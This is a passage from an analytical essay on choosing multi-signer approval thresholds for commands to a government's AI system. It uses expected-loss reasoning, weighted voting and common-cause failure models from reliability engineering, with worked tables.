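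Instead of minimising expected loss, a government could set a maximum acceptable W and choose the lowest threshold that meets it. Nuclear weapons designers work to similar limits. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as an aircraft crash. Weapons must also detonate when the President orders it, but the department treats reliability as a separate requirement. Designers may trade safety features for performance as long as the weapon stays within the limits. Some weapons, for example, don't use the explosive least sensitive to shock because it is heavier and bulkier.

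For the seven signers, possible ceilings on W lead to these rules:

| Ceiling on W | Lowest threshold that meets it | Legitimate commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4-of-7 | 0.27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5-of-7 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 6-of-7 | 15% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 7-of-7 | 52% |

A ceiling is easier to apply than expected loss because it requires only a, and not the frequency of coup attempts or the harm from a successful one, but it leaves out B. A ceiling of 1 in 5,000 permits the 4-of-7 rule, which lets through about one illegitimate command in 5,200. Tightening the ceiling to 1 in 5,500 requires 5-of-7, which blocks nine times as many legitimate commands, though the official who sets the ceiling might regard the two ceilings as interchangeable.

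Adding a ceiling on B prevents this, but the panel may then have to grow. With seven signers, no threshold keeps both W below one in a million and B below 1%. The smallest panel that meets both limits has eleven members, under a 7-of-11 rule.

Ceilings can also produce inconsistent choices. Abrahamsen and Aven (2008) show in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making* that ceilings can violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which a choice between two options should not depend on outcomes that are the same under both.

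Suppose a government caps the overall chance of a wrongful authorization at 0.001 and, within that cap, picks the rule that blocks the fewest legitimate commands. If someone is certain to attempt an illegitimate command, the chance under 3-of-7 is 0.0038, so the government must use 4-of-7. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the government will cancel the AI system before anyone uses it. The overall chance under 3-of-7 falls to 0.00038, so the government switches to 3-of-7. Yet the threshold matters only if the system goes ahead, and in that case the signers and the stakes are the same as before. Minimising expected loss would give the same answer with or without the chance of cancellation.

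### Whether anyone can price a catastrophe

The main objection to expected loss is that nobody can put a price on the seizure of a country. In *What should OIRA do?*, a comment on how the US government reviews regulations, Ackerman (2009) accepts that officials should quantify costs and benefits where they can, but objects to the last step, in which analysts convert things that have no market price into "pseudo-prices". The stakes ratio avoids part of this problem because it needs no prices in money, but someone must still judge how many blocked commands would be as bad as one wrongful authorization.

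Even a judge who is willing to estimate the average loss from a wrongful authorization may lack the evidence to do so. Weitzman, an economist who studied climate catastrophes, found that finite data cannot put tight limits on the most extreme losses, and that these losses can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. No government has yet lost power to an obedient robot army, so the average loss might depend almost entirely on outcomes that nobody has observed.

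If R has no upper limit, it can pass about 612 million, at which point Sah's formula calls for eight signatures from the seven signers. This means that the AI system should not be able to carry out the command at all. That may be the right policy for some commands, but blocking others, such as a command to defend the country against an attack, could also be a catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, warn that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when a society faces several potential catastrophes and evaluates each in isolation. A government makes a similar mistake if it treats the harm from a wrongful command as unlimited but not the harm from blocking a legitimate one.

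Defenders of expected loss can reply that choosing any threshold implies a range for R. As Li and Hai point out, each rule's expected loss is a straight line when plotted against R, so the points where the lines cross show where each rule is best. In the running example, 5-of-7 is best only if R is between 122 and about 20,900. If illegitimate attempts are a hundredth as common as legitimate commands, a government that adopts this rule is acting as though a wrongful authorization were between 12,000 and 2.1 million times as harmful as a blocked command. Capping W at one in a million also implies a range, because it leads to 6-of-7, which is best only if R is above 20,900.

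Inferring values from choices also has pitfalls. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) reviews the judge Richard Posner's attempt to do this for catastrophic risks. Posner divided the yearly spending on avoiding a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, and treated the result as the probability implied by the spending. For an asteroid two kilometres wide, the implied probability was about one in 800 million a year. The estimated probability was one in 250,000, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

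Parson found that conclusion persuasive but criticised the method for comparing total spending with total loss instead of estimating what a little more spending would achieve. If no available measure could reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it would be zero, however terrible the loss. The ranges for R avoid this error because they are based on the effect of requiring one more or one fewer signature.

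Choosing a threshold implies a range for R even if officials decline to name a value, but it doesn't establish which value is right. Officials may have picked 5-of-7 out of habit or as a political compromise, without any view of the relative harms. The implied range also depends on the other inputs. If each signer's corruption probability were 0.10 instead of 0.05, 5-of-7 would imply an R between 9 and 729.

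## Signers who fail in both ways or differ from one another

Sah's formula uses the same two probabilities for every signer and treats each failure separately. Real officials fit neither simplification, because coercion can raise a and u together, and a judge may be harder to corrupt than a minister but also harder to reach.

### Four states of a key

Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, models both kinds of failure together. Each key to a cryptocurrency wallet is in one of four states, which depend on whether the owner can use it and whether an attacker can. The states translate to officials as follows:

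| State | Can the owner sign? | Can an attacker sign? | An official in this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | No | Signs legitimate commands and no others |
| Lost | No | No | Is dead, out of reach or unwilling to sign anything |
| Leaked | Yes | Yes | Signs whatever arrives, or has a key that a thief has copied |
| Stolen | No | Yes | Signs for the plotters, willingly or under threat, and for nobody else |

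A signer's corruption probability is the sum of its leak and theft probabilities, and its unavailability probability is the sum of its loss and theft probabilities. Eyal assumes that keys fail independently.

A wallet succeeds only if the owner can gather enough keys and the attacker cannot. If both can, Eyal counts it as a failure, because the two would bid against each other to have their transactions processed first, and the attacker could profitably bid almost everything in the wallet. Ray and Saraswathi settle this case with a coin flip. The closest equivalent for a government is a coup in progress, in which loyal officials order the robots back to barracks while plotters order them to seize the capital. If both orders carry enough signatures, the plotters may do their damage before the loyal order takes effect, so Eyal's stricter treatment seems to fit better.

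In peacetime, legitimate and illegitimate commands usually come up on separate occasions, so the expected loss B + R × W still applies. During a coup, both failures are part of the same event, so adding W and B counts some of the harm twice.

### When a second signer makes things worse

Suppose a signer has a 3% chance of being lost, a 3% chance of being leaked and a 4% chance of being stolen, which leaves a 90% chance of being safe. If this signer has sole authority, the arrangement fails 10% of the time.

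With a second, identical signer, a rule that requires both signatures succeeds if both signers are safe, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. It also succeeds if one is safe and the other leaked, because the plotters then hold only one of the two signatures they need. That adds 2 × 0.90 × 0.03, or 0.054, so the rule fails 13.6% of the time. A rule that accepts either signature succeeds if both signers are safe or if one is safe and the other lost, and with these numbers it also fails 13.6% of the time.

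Requiring a second signature helps when the first signer is leaked and the second is safe, but hurts when the first is safe and the second is lost or stolen. Each case includes one safe signer, so requiring both signatures is an improvement only if the leak probability exceeds the loss and theft probabilities combined. By the same reasoning, accepting either signature is an improvement only if the loss probability exceeds the leak and theft probabilities combined. When the loss and leak probabilities differ by less than the theft probability, as they do here, Eyal finds that one key alone is best.

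Adding W and B would not show this. When a and u are both 0.07, the sum is 0.14 for all three arrangements, because it counts the theft of a sole signer's key twice, as a wrongful authorization and as a blocked command.

### Three signers and more

Three keys allow 18 rules, including ones that ignore a key or treat the keys unequally. Eyal calculated the failure probability of each and found that the common 2-of-3 rule is best over a wide range of realistic values if loss and leak are about equally likely. If loss is much more likely than leak, any one key should be enough, and if leak is much more likely, the rule should require all three.

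When theft is the only danger, adding a key helps only if it makes the total odd. A 2-of-3 rule survives one theft, and so do 2-of-4 and 3-of-4 rules. No four-key rule survives two thefts, because two stolen keys can satisfy a threshold of two or less and block a threshold of three or more. If each key has a 5% chance of theft, going from 2-of-3 to either 2-of-4 or 3-of-4 raises the failure rate from 0.73% to 1.4%, since there is one more key to steal. A 3-of-5 rule survives two thefts and fails only 0.12% of the time. A government worried mainly about coercion would therefore gain nothing from adding an eighth signer to a panel of seven.

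With four identical keys and some risk of theft, Eyal's search often picked an asymmetric rule that requires either one particular key and any of the other three, or all of those three. This is the same as giving the first key two votes and the others one each, and requiring three of the five votes. Multiplying out the probabilities shows that this rule fails exactly as often as a 2-of-3 rule that doesn't use the fourth key. If loss and leak each have a probability of 0.01 and theft 0.02, both rules fail 0.41% of the time, compared with 0.52% for 2-of-4 or 3-of-4. The asymmetric rule is therefore a better way to use four identical signers than 2-of-4 or 3-of-4, but appointing a fourth signer doesn't improve on 2-of-3.

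The asymmetric rule, which gives one signer two votes, does become useful when that signer is more reliable than the rest. Suppose theft is the only danger, and its probability is 2% for the signer with two votes and 5% for each of the other three. The asymmetric rule then fails 0.30% of the time, compared with 0.44% for a 2-of-3 rule with the reliable signer and two of the others.

The kind of failure can matter more than how often signers fail. Eyal gave each of three keys a 10% chance of failing in some way and varied how that 10% was divided:

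| How each key can fail | Best rule | Chance that the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Loss 10% | 1-of-3 | 0.001 |
| Leak 10% | 3-of-3 | 0.001 |
| Loss 5%, leak 5% | 2-of-3 | 0.0145 |
| Theft 10% | 2-of-3 | 0.028 |

Theft is 28 times as dangerous as loss because any threshold that guards against theft involves a tradeoff. If keys can only be lost, the owner can set the threshold at one without helping a thief. A stolen key harms the owner whether the threshold is high or low.

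This suggests looking for ways to turn key theft into key loss. A threatened official might, for example, have a secret way to disable the key. If this always worked and the government also lowered the threshold from 2-of-3 to 1-of-3, the chance of failure in Eyal's example could fall from 0.028 to 0.001. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the chance would stay at 0.028, but each failure would block a command without also allowing a wrongful authorization. Eyal's model treats the two outcomes as equally bad because the owner loses the money either way. A government with a high stakes ratio would value the change even without lowering the threshold, and would generally want higher thresholds than Eyal's results suggest.

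### Using weak signers well

The number of possible rules grows so fast that Eyal could check all of them only for up to five keys. In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Mouallem and Eyal (2023) developed a faster search that comes close to the best rule for up to twelve keys. They also proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, no procedure succeeds more often than the best rule that only lists which combinations of keys are enough.

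Their search found that keys most designers would reject can be useful. Suppose two ordinary signers each have a key with a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being leaked. Requiring both signatures fails 2% of the time, almost always because a key is lost. If the rule also accepts the signature of an official who cannot be corrupted but is out of reach 30% of the time, it fails only 0.6% of the time. Similarly, an official who always answers but is fooled 30% of the time is useful if the rule requires that official's signature plus one of the two ordinary ones.

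The first of these rules depends heavily on the assumption that the hard-to-reach official cannot sign an illegitimate command. If that official had a 2% chance of signing one, the new rule would fail 2.6% of the time, more often than the 2-of-2 rule it replaced. Any rule that lets one person act alone depends on that person's probability of signing an illegitimate command, and nobody can show that this probability is zero for a human being.

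Commands that can wait could also be protected by a delay. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (Maram, Kelkar and Eyal, 2024) studies procedures that notify the rightful owner of a request and allow some time to cancel it. A similar delay would help most with leaked signers, since the honest side can still sign a cancellation.

### Why the evidence adds up

Eyal and Mouallem search for the best rule by computer. When legitimate and illegitimate commands arise separately, a short calculation gives the best rule directly, even if every signer is different.

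As in the seven-signer example, the AI system should act if the pattern of signatures favours a legitimate command by more than R to 1. But each signer now has separate likelihood ratios, the factors by which a signature or its absence shifts the evidence. If the signers are independent, signer i's approval multiplies the evidence by (1 − uᵢ)/aᵢ, and signer i's absence divides it by (1 − aᵢ)/uᵢ.

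Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each signature contributes a fixed number of points. The difference between a signer's approval and that signer's absence is the signer's weight:

wᵢ = ln[(1 − aᵢ)(1 − uᵢ)/(aᵢuᵢ)]

The command should go ahead if the weights of those who signed add up to more than ln R + Σ ln((1 − aᵢ)/uᵢ), where Σ runs over the whole panel. If all the signers are identical, dividing by their common weight gives Sah's formula again. A signer who is as likely to approve an illegitimate command as a legitimate one has a weight of zero, and removing them from the panel would not change the decision.

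Economists usually trace weighted votes of this kind to *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982), which considers groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. If a member is right with probability p, whichever option is correct, the best weight for that member's vote is ln(p/(1 − p)). Shapley and Grofman proved the same theorem in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), then learned that engineers already had the mathematics, including in a 1961 thesis by Pierce on making digital systems reliable. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, by Chair and Varshney, derives a version for sensor networks with separate rates for false alarms and missed detections, which corresponds to separate values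 of a and u.

### A minister, a judge and an agency head

Suppose that the three officials from the 2-of-3 example have these probabilities:

| Signer | a | u | Likelihood ratio if signed | Likelihood ratio against if missing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | 0.10 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 18 | 5.14 |
| Judge | 0.01 | 0.10 | 90 | 9.9 | 6.79 |
| Agency head | 0.05 | 0.10 | 18 | 9.5 | 5.14 |

The minister and the agency head have equal weights although they fail differently. The minister's signature is weaker evidence that a request is legitimate, because the minister is easier to corrupt, but a missing signature from the minister is stronger evidence that the request is illegitimate.

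If the judge and the minister sign and the agency head does not, the evidence is 90 × 9.5 ÷ 9.5, or 90 to 1 in favour of the command. The judge and the agency head without the minister also give 90 to 1. The minister and the agency head without the judge give only 9.5 × 18 ÷ 9.9, or about 17 to 1. For any R between 17 and 90, the best rule therefore requires the judge and at least one of the other two. This is a 2-of-3 rule with a judicial veto, which is close to an arrangement Forethought suggested on political grounds.

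With R at 50, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | W | B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three | 0.0064 | 0.019 | 0.339 |
| All three | 0.00005 | 0.2305 | 0.233 |
| The judge and one other | 0.00145 | 0.1045 | 0.177 |

Treating the judge differently cuts the expected loss by about a quarter compared with the best rule that treats everyone alike.

The gain can be larger when abilities vary more. Shapley and Grofman consider five people who make independent yes-or-no judgements, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one of the two best people decide. Weighted voting is right 92.7% of the time. The two best people decide if they agree, and the other three break the tie if they do not. The weights need not be exact, because any weights that let the same groups of people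 carry a decision produce the same rule.

### Whether the gain is worth having

That tolerance has limits. In the three-official example, suppose that the judge's corruption probability is really 0.05. Requiring the judge and one other official then has an expected loss of 0.467, compared with 0.243 for requiring all three. The judge rule therefore raises expected loss by 0.224 if the government has misjudged the judge in this way, but lowers it by 0.056 if the government's original, lower estimate is right. If these are the only two possibilities, the government should use the judge rule only when it is at least 80% sure of the lower estimate.

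Few governments could be that sure of a difference between one in a hundred and one in twenty. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies voting when each person's ability must be estimated from past decisions. It shows that no rule is then best for every possible set of abilities, and it gives a number of past decisions that is enough to keep the estimated weights close to the true ones. For three people who are each wrong 5% of the time, its formula requires about 3,400 recorded decisions per person to keep every weight within 1 of its true value of 2.94, with 95% confidence. The formula is cautious. A rougher statistical estimate is nearer 120, but even that is far more illegitimate commands than any judge will ever receive.

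Weighted votes also concentrate power, and a small change in one accuracy estimate can determine whether one person decides alone. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best rule lets the third person decide alone, because that person's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two. If the first person's accuracy rises to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority. Letting one person decide defeats the purpose for a government that wants to prevent any one person from controlling its AI, even when that rule is mathematically optimal.

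A signer's power can also exceed their share of the votes. The rule that requires the judge and one other signer is equivalent to giving the judge two votes and the minister and agency head one each, with three needed to pass. The judge has half the votes but, if signatures arrive in random order, provides the deciding signature two thirds of the time. The minister and agency head each provide it one sixth of the time. These fractions are the signers' scores on the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power.

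Someone also has to assign the weights, and a head of state could appoint a loyal judge, certify that judge as the most trustworthy signer, and so gain a veto over the AI system through a formula that looks impartial. Equal votes leave less room for this because appointing an ally yields only one vote among several. In the example, the best equal-vote rule has an expected loss about a third higher than the weighted rule. That increase seems acceptable given how uncertain the estimates are, except where there are independent reasons for an office, such as a court, to hold a veto regardless of who occupies it.

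## How common causes change the arithmetic

The calculations so far assume that signers fail independently. But officials in the same government share briefings and communications networks and face the same crises, any of which can corrupt several signers at once or make them unavailable.

Engineers have studied shared failures since the 1970s, mainly in nuclear plants, because they defeat the purpose of installing backup parts. In their lecture slides *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is the feature that exposes several parts to the root cause. For signers, a forged intelligence report could be the root cause, and the panel's reliance on one intelligence agency would be the coupling factor. Training officials to spot forgeries reduces both shared and separate failures, while giving them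 different sources of intelligence reduces only the shared ones.

The slides also distinguish a shock that disables several parts at once from a stress that wears them all down over time. The simple models of each below keep every signer's corruption probability at 0.05 and unavailability probability at 0.10, so any change in W or B comes only from dependence between signers.

### A failure probability that all signers share

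Suppose the signers' corruptibility depends on the political climate. Each signer might have a 1% chance of approving an illegitimate command in a quiet year and a 20% chance in a year when a leader is buying loyalty. If the signers decide independently within each climate, the binomial formula gives W for that climate, and the overall W is the average across climates, weighted by how likely each climate is.

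The beta-binomial model calculates this average when the shared probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The chance that exactly k of n signers are corrupted is:

P(k) = C(n, k) · [α(α + 1)…(α + k − 1)] · [β(β + 1)…(β + n − k − 1)] ÷ [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + n − 1)]

When k is 0 or n, the bracket with no terms equals 1. W is the sum of P(k) from k = m to n, as before. Each signer's corruption probability is a = α/(α + β), and the pairwise correlation is:

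ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

The correlation ρ is 0 if signers fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If ρ is positive, learning that one signer is corrupted raises the probability that another is corrupted from a to a + (1 − a)ρ.

For a = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, α is 0.45 and β is 8.55. The shared probability then has a 36% chance of being below 1% and about a 5% chance of being above 20%. This ρ is illustrative, and the next section compares it with measured correlations. The same arithmetic applies if the climate never changes but the government is unsure how corruptible its signers are, because one corrupted signer would be evidence that the others are more corruptible than it thought.

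With these values, the first signer is corrupted 5% of the time. Given that, a second is corrupted 14.5% of the time, a third 22% and a fourth 29%. Four particular signers are therefore all corrupted with a probability of 0.00046, which is 74 times the independent figure of 0.05⁴. The results for the whole panel are:

| Rule | W, independent | W, ρ = 0.1 | B, independent | B, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
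| 3-of-7 | 0.0038 | 0.024 | 0.00018 | 0.0056 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.00019 | 0.0067 | 0.0027 | 0.021 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.000006 | 0.0016 | 0.026 | 0.065 |
| 6-of-7 | 0.0000001 | 0.00027 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 7-of-7 | 0.0000000008 | 0.000027 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

A correlation that sounds modest makes a wrongful authorization 35 times as likely under 4-of-7, and about 260 times as likely under 5-of-7, as it would be if signers were corrupted independently. Extra signatures still help, but going from four to five divides W, the probability of a wrongful authorization, by about 4 instead of 32.

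*Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, 2008) shows what choosing a beta distribution assumes. In the beta-binomial model, if an investigator checks some of the signers, the correlation between any two unchecked signers depends only on how many were checked, not on how many of those were corrupt. No other model of interchangeable signers has this property. There is no obvious reason to expect it of real officials, so the model is best treated as a convenient way to spread out the number of failures, and its results for high thresholds depend on the shape of the beta distribution.

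### An event that reaches everyone

A successful forgery or a seized communications centre might affect the whole panel at once. The usual model for such a shock is the beta-factor model, which Fleming introduced in 1975. It is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026). The model divides each part's failures into those that affect only that part and those that disable every part together. The beta factor is the fraction in the second group, called the common-cause share here to avoid confusion with the β above.

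If a tenth of a = 0.05 comes from an event that corrupts everyone, that event has a probability of 0.005. When it happens, the plotters have every signature they could need. When it does not, each signer is corrupted independently with a probability of about 0.045. Writing c for the chance of the event:

W = c + (1 − c) × (the binomial sum for W, with a replaced by (a − c)/(1 − c))

For the 4-of-7 rule, this gives W = 0.0051, of which the common event contributes 0.005. For 5-of-7, 6-of-7 and 7-of-7, W is 0.0050. No choice of m and n can bring W below 0.005, so a rule requiring 700 of 1,000 signatures would do no better than 5-of-7.

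Rausand and Lundteigen observe this in machines too. The common-cause term in their formulas is the same whether a system needs one working part out of two or two out of three, because the model assumes that a shared event disables every part.

The probability of a blocked command, B, has a similar floor. If a tenth of u comes from an event that makes every signer unavailable at once, B is at least 0.01. B is then 0.012 under 4-of-7, 0.030 under 5-of-7 and 0.14 under 6-of-7.

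Because of these floors, preventing the corrupting event is much more valuable than requiring more signatures. At a stakes ratio of 1,000, reducing the chance of the event from 0.005 to 0.0005 lowers the expected loss by about 4.5 units, where one unit is the harm from blocking every legitimate command. Going from 5-of-7 to 6-of-7 lowers the expected loss from wrongful authorizations by only 0.0036 units and raises the expected loss from blocked commands by 0.107 units.

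The common event also makes unanimous approval weaker evidence that a command is legitimate than approval by six of the seven signers. Exactly six signatures are about six million times as likely on a legitimate command as on an illegitimate one, because an illegitimate command could collect exactly six only if six officials were corrupted separately. All seven signatures are only about 100 times as likely on a legitimate command, because the common event produces seven signatures whenever it happens. A government could not exploit this difference by rejecting unanimous commands, since plotters who controlled all seven signers would leave one signature off.

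### Events that reach only some signers

Few real events would corrupt every signer. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a study of offshore oil and gas installations, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) point out that under the beta-factor model, a shared event can never disable just two or three components in a group of four. Such partial events do occur in practice.

The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, refines the analysis by allowing parts, or here signers, to survive a shock. Shocks arrive at random, and each shock causes each part to fail independently with a fixed probability. Suppose that a forged briefing accompanies 2% of illegitimate commands and deceives each signer half the time. This adds 0.01 to each signer's probability of corruption. If an event with probability 0.01 corrupted every signer instead, W would be at least 0.01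 at every threshold. The forged briefing alone produces at least four signatures with probability 0.01, at least five with probability 0.0045, at least six with probability 0.00125 and all seven with probability 0.00016. Raising the threshold helps here because the briefing seldom deceives every signer.

Rausand and Lundteigen note that it is hard to estimate how often shocks happen, because the estimate requires a record of the shocks that caused no failures. A government would have to count the forged briefings that fooled nobody, including any that went unnoticed.

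The alpha-factor model avoids this by describing only events that caused at least one failure. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, calls it one of the standard models in US nuclear plants. Its inputs are the fractions of failure events that involve exactly one part, exactly two, and so on. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, give the conversion from these fractions to the rate at which one particular group of parts fails together. For small probabilities and a panel of n signers, it becomes approximately:

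Chance that one event corrupts a particular group of j = a × [j fⱼ ÷ (f₁ + 2f₂ + … + n fₙ)] ÷ C(n − 1, j − 1)

Here fⱼ is the fraction of events that involve exactly j signers. Multiplying fⱼ by j gives larger events more weight, because an event that corrupts three signers adds to the corruption probability of each of them. The last term divides the result among the groups of size j that include a given signer.

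Troffaes and colleagues give an example of a four-part system in which an analyst initially expects 95% of failure events to involve one part, 3% two, 1.5% three and 0.5% all four. If the same percentages apply to four signers with a = 0.05, the probability that one event corrupts all four is 0.0009, and the probability that one event corrupts exactly three is 0.0028. Shared events alone therefore give a W of 0.0037 under a 3-of-4 rule and 0.0009 under 4-of-4. Shared events make up 5% of all events but account for 11.6% of each signer's corruption probability. With that 11.6% share, the beta-factor model would give a W of 0.0058 under either rule.

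These fractions are hard to estimate because large events are rare. In the same example, the analyst observes 36 failure events, of which 35 involve one part and one involves two. Combining this record with the initial expectations gives an estimate of 0.001 for the fraction of events that disable all four parts, and a W of about 0.0002 for the 4-of-4 rule. Combining it instead with an initial assumption that the four event sizes are equally likely gives an estimate of 0.025 and a W of about 0.004. Troffaes and colleagues call such variation "somewhat alarming" and propose reporting a range based on several starting points instead of a single figure.

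A simpler refinement keeps a single common-cause parameter and multiplies it by a correction factor that depends on the rule. Engineers write this factor as C_MooN, where N is the number of parts and M is the number that must work. This refinement also redefines the parameter as the chance that, when one part fails, a particular second part fails at the same time.

For three parts, the method assumes that when two have failed, the third also fails half the time. If Q is the chance that one part fails and b is the new parameter, the probability that all three fail together is 0.5bQ, and each of the three pairs has the same probability of failing without the third. The correction factor is therefore 0.5 if only a triple failure defeats the system, and 2 (3 × 0.5 + 0.5) if a double failure is enough.

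Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, list the factors for up to six parts. To apply them to W, "working" has to mean resisting corruption. An m-of-n rule stops an illegitimate command if at least n − m + 1 signers resist, so M is n − m + 1. For B, working means being available, and M is simply m. With b = 0.1, a = 0.05 and u = 0.10, shared events contribute the following amounts for a panel of six:

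| Rule | Factor for W | Shared part of W | Factor for B | Shared part of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 1.9 | 0.0095 | 1.2 | 0.012 |
| 4-of-6 | 1.2 | 0.0060 | 1.9 | 0.019 |
| 5-of-6 | 0.6 | 0.0030 | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| 6-of-6 | 0.15 | 0.00075 | none listed | – |

The floor now falls as the threshold rises, but requiring a fifth signature only halves it. The factors come from expert judgement about industrial equipment, and nobody has calibrated them for people. If three members of a panel owed their posts to the same leader, for example, an event that corrupted two of them might corrupt the third much more than half the time.

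### What happens to the best threshold

The test for requiring another signature still compares R with the chance that exactly m signers are available divided by the chance that exactly m are corrupted. With the beta-binomial model at ρ = 0.1 for both kinds of failure, the values of R that justify each step are:

| Step | R needed, independent | R needed, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a fourth signature | 0.72 | 0.91 |
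| Require a fifth | 122 | 8.6 |
| Require a sixth | 20,900 | 85 |
| Require a seventh | 3.6 million | 1,030 |
| Forbid the command | 612 million | 21,400 |

At R = 1,000, the best rule changes from 5-of-7 to 6-of-7, for which W is about 0.00027 and B is about 0.18. The expected loss is 0.45 under 6-of-7, 0.46 under 7-of-7 and 1.64 under 5-of-7. A government that assumed independence would choose 5-of-7, and its expected loss would be more than three times that of 6-of-7. The expected loss under the best rule is now 14 times what it was with independent signers.

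Even a small correlation can change which threshold is best. At R = 1,000, requiring a sixth signature becomes worthwhile once ρ exceeds about 0.03. Correlated corruption causes this shift, and 5-of-7 remains the best rule if only absences are correlated.

The higher threshold is best because four or five signatures are weaker evidence that a command is legitimate when failures are correlated. A bad climate makes it more likely that several signers are corrupted at once. For the same reason, forbidding the command becomes the best policy at an R of 21,400 instead of 612 million. At that point, even seven signatures are not strong enough evidence to justify acting.

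The beta-factor model leads to different advice. If common causes account for a tenth of each kind of failure, 5-of-7 is still the best threshold at R = 1,000, because requiring a sixth signature doesn't protect against an event that corrupts every signer. But its expected loss is 5.03, compared with 1 for forbidding the command. Once R passes about 194, no threshold is better than forbidding the command. Whether a government should raise m in response to common causes therefore depends on how many signers a shared event can affect.

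### Why adding signers stops helping

With independent signers, enlarging a panel while keeping the same threshold fraction makes W fall exponentially. With a shared failure probability, W levels off:

| Rule | W, independent | W, ρ = 0.1 | B, independent | B, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.0073 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| 4-of-6 | 0.000086 | 0.0038 | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| 6-of-9 | 0.0000012 | 0.0014 | 0.0083 | 0.044 |
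| 20-of-30 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.00013 | 0.00009 | 0.037 |
| Two thirds of a very large panel | 0 | 0.000016 | 0 | 0.031 |

A large panel averages out the signers' individual differences, but not the conditions that affect them all. If the shared corruption probability is 20% on some occasion, close to 20% of a very large panel will be corrupted, too few to meet a two-thirds threshold. If it is 70%, close to 70% will be corrupted, which is enough. As the panel grows, W therefore tends to the chance that the shared corruption probability exceeds m/n, and B tends to the chance that the shared unavailability probability exceeds 1 − m/n.

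The benefit of adding signers soon runs out, as Hisakado and colleagues' formula for the variance of the number of failures shows. With a correlation of 0.1, the share of failed signers varies as much in a panel of seven as it would among 4.4 independent signers. However large the panel, the share never varies less than it would among 1/ρ, or ten, independent signers. Enlarging the panel from three to thirty barely helps with blocked commands. W improves for longer, since a shared corruption probability above two thirds is very unlikely under the beta distribution, but the 20-of-30 rule is still far less safe than it would be if signers were independent.

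This limit does not depend on the beta distribution. Hisakado and colleagues cite a theorem by de Finetti, which says that any unlimited supply of interchangeable yes-or-no events behaves as though the events share a randomly drawn probability and are otherwise independent. The beta-factor model also fits this description, with a shared corruption probability that has a 0.005 chance of being 1 and is otherwise about 0.045. For any m/n between about 0.045 and 1, the chance that this probability exceeds m/n is therefore 0.005, the floor found earlier.

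### Why pairwise correlation does not settle the answer

Panels can have the same joint probabilities for every pair of signers and still have very different values of W, so a government cannot rely on an estimate of ρ alone to read the right threshold off a table.

Suppose that three signers are all corrupted together a quarter of the time, and that each is corrupted alone another quarter of the time. Each signer is then corrupted half the time. Any two are both corrupted a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But if the signers were independent, all three would be corrupted only an eighth of the time. W is therefore twice as high as independence predicts under a 3-of-3 rule, and half as high under 2-of-3.

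*Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (Torrado, 2026) compares two versions of a five-part system. In the first, the parts depend on each other only in pairs. The second adds a dependence among groups of four but keeps the joint behaviour of every pair the same, so measurements on pairs cannot distinguish the two. If each part is a signer who is unavailable 10% of the time, and the added dependence is positive, legitimate commands succeed more often in the second version than in the first under 3-of-5 and 5-of-5 rules, and less often under 1-of-5, 2-of-5 and 4-of-5.

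The effects in Torrado's example are small. If every pair of parts has a rank correlation of 0.1, then under the paper's conditions a positive four-way dependence can change a rule's reliability by at most about 1.2 percentage points, and by less than 0.05 points when parts fail 10% of the time. The example proves that pairwise correlations are not enough to determine a rule's reliability, but the mathematical family it uses permits only weak dependence.

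Lagos and Ávila found much larger differences. They adjusted six failure models to agree on every pair of parts. In each model, for any two parts, a fifth of each part's failure rate came from events that also disabled the other. In systems of 30 parts, the first failure event disabled an average of 1.24 to 6.0 parts, depending on the model.

The seven-signer example behaves in the same way. A common-cause share of one tenth gives a pairwise correlation for corruption of 0.095, almost the same as the 0.1 in the beta-binomial model. The two models nevertheless disagree about W:

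| Rule | W, shared probability | W, event that corrupts everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 0.024 | 0.0078 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.0067 | 0.0051 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0016 | 0.0050 |
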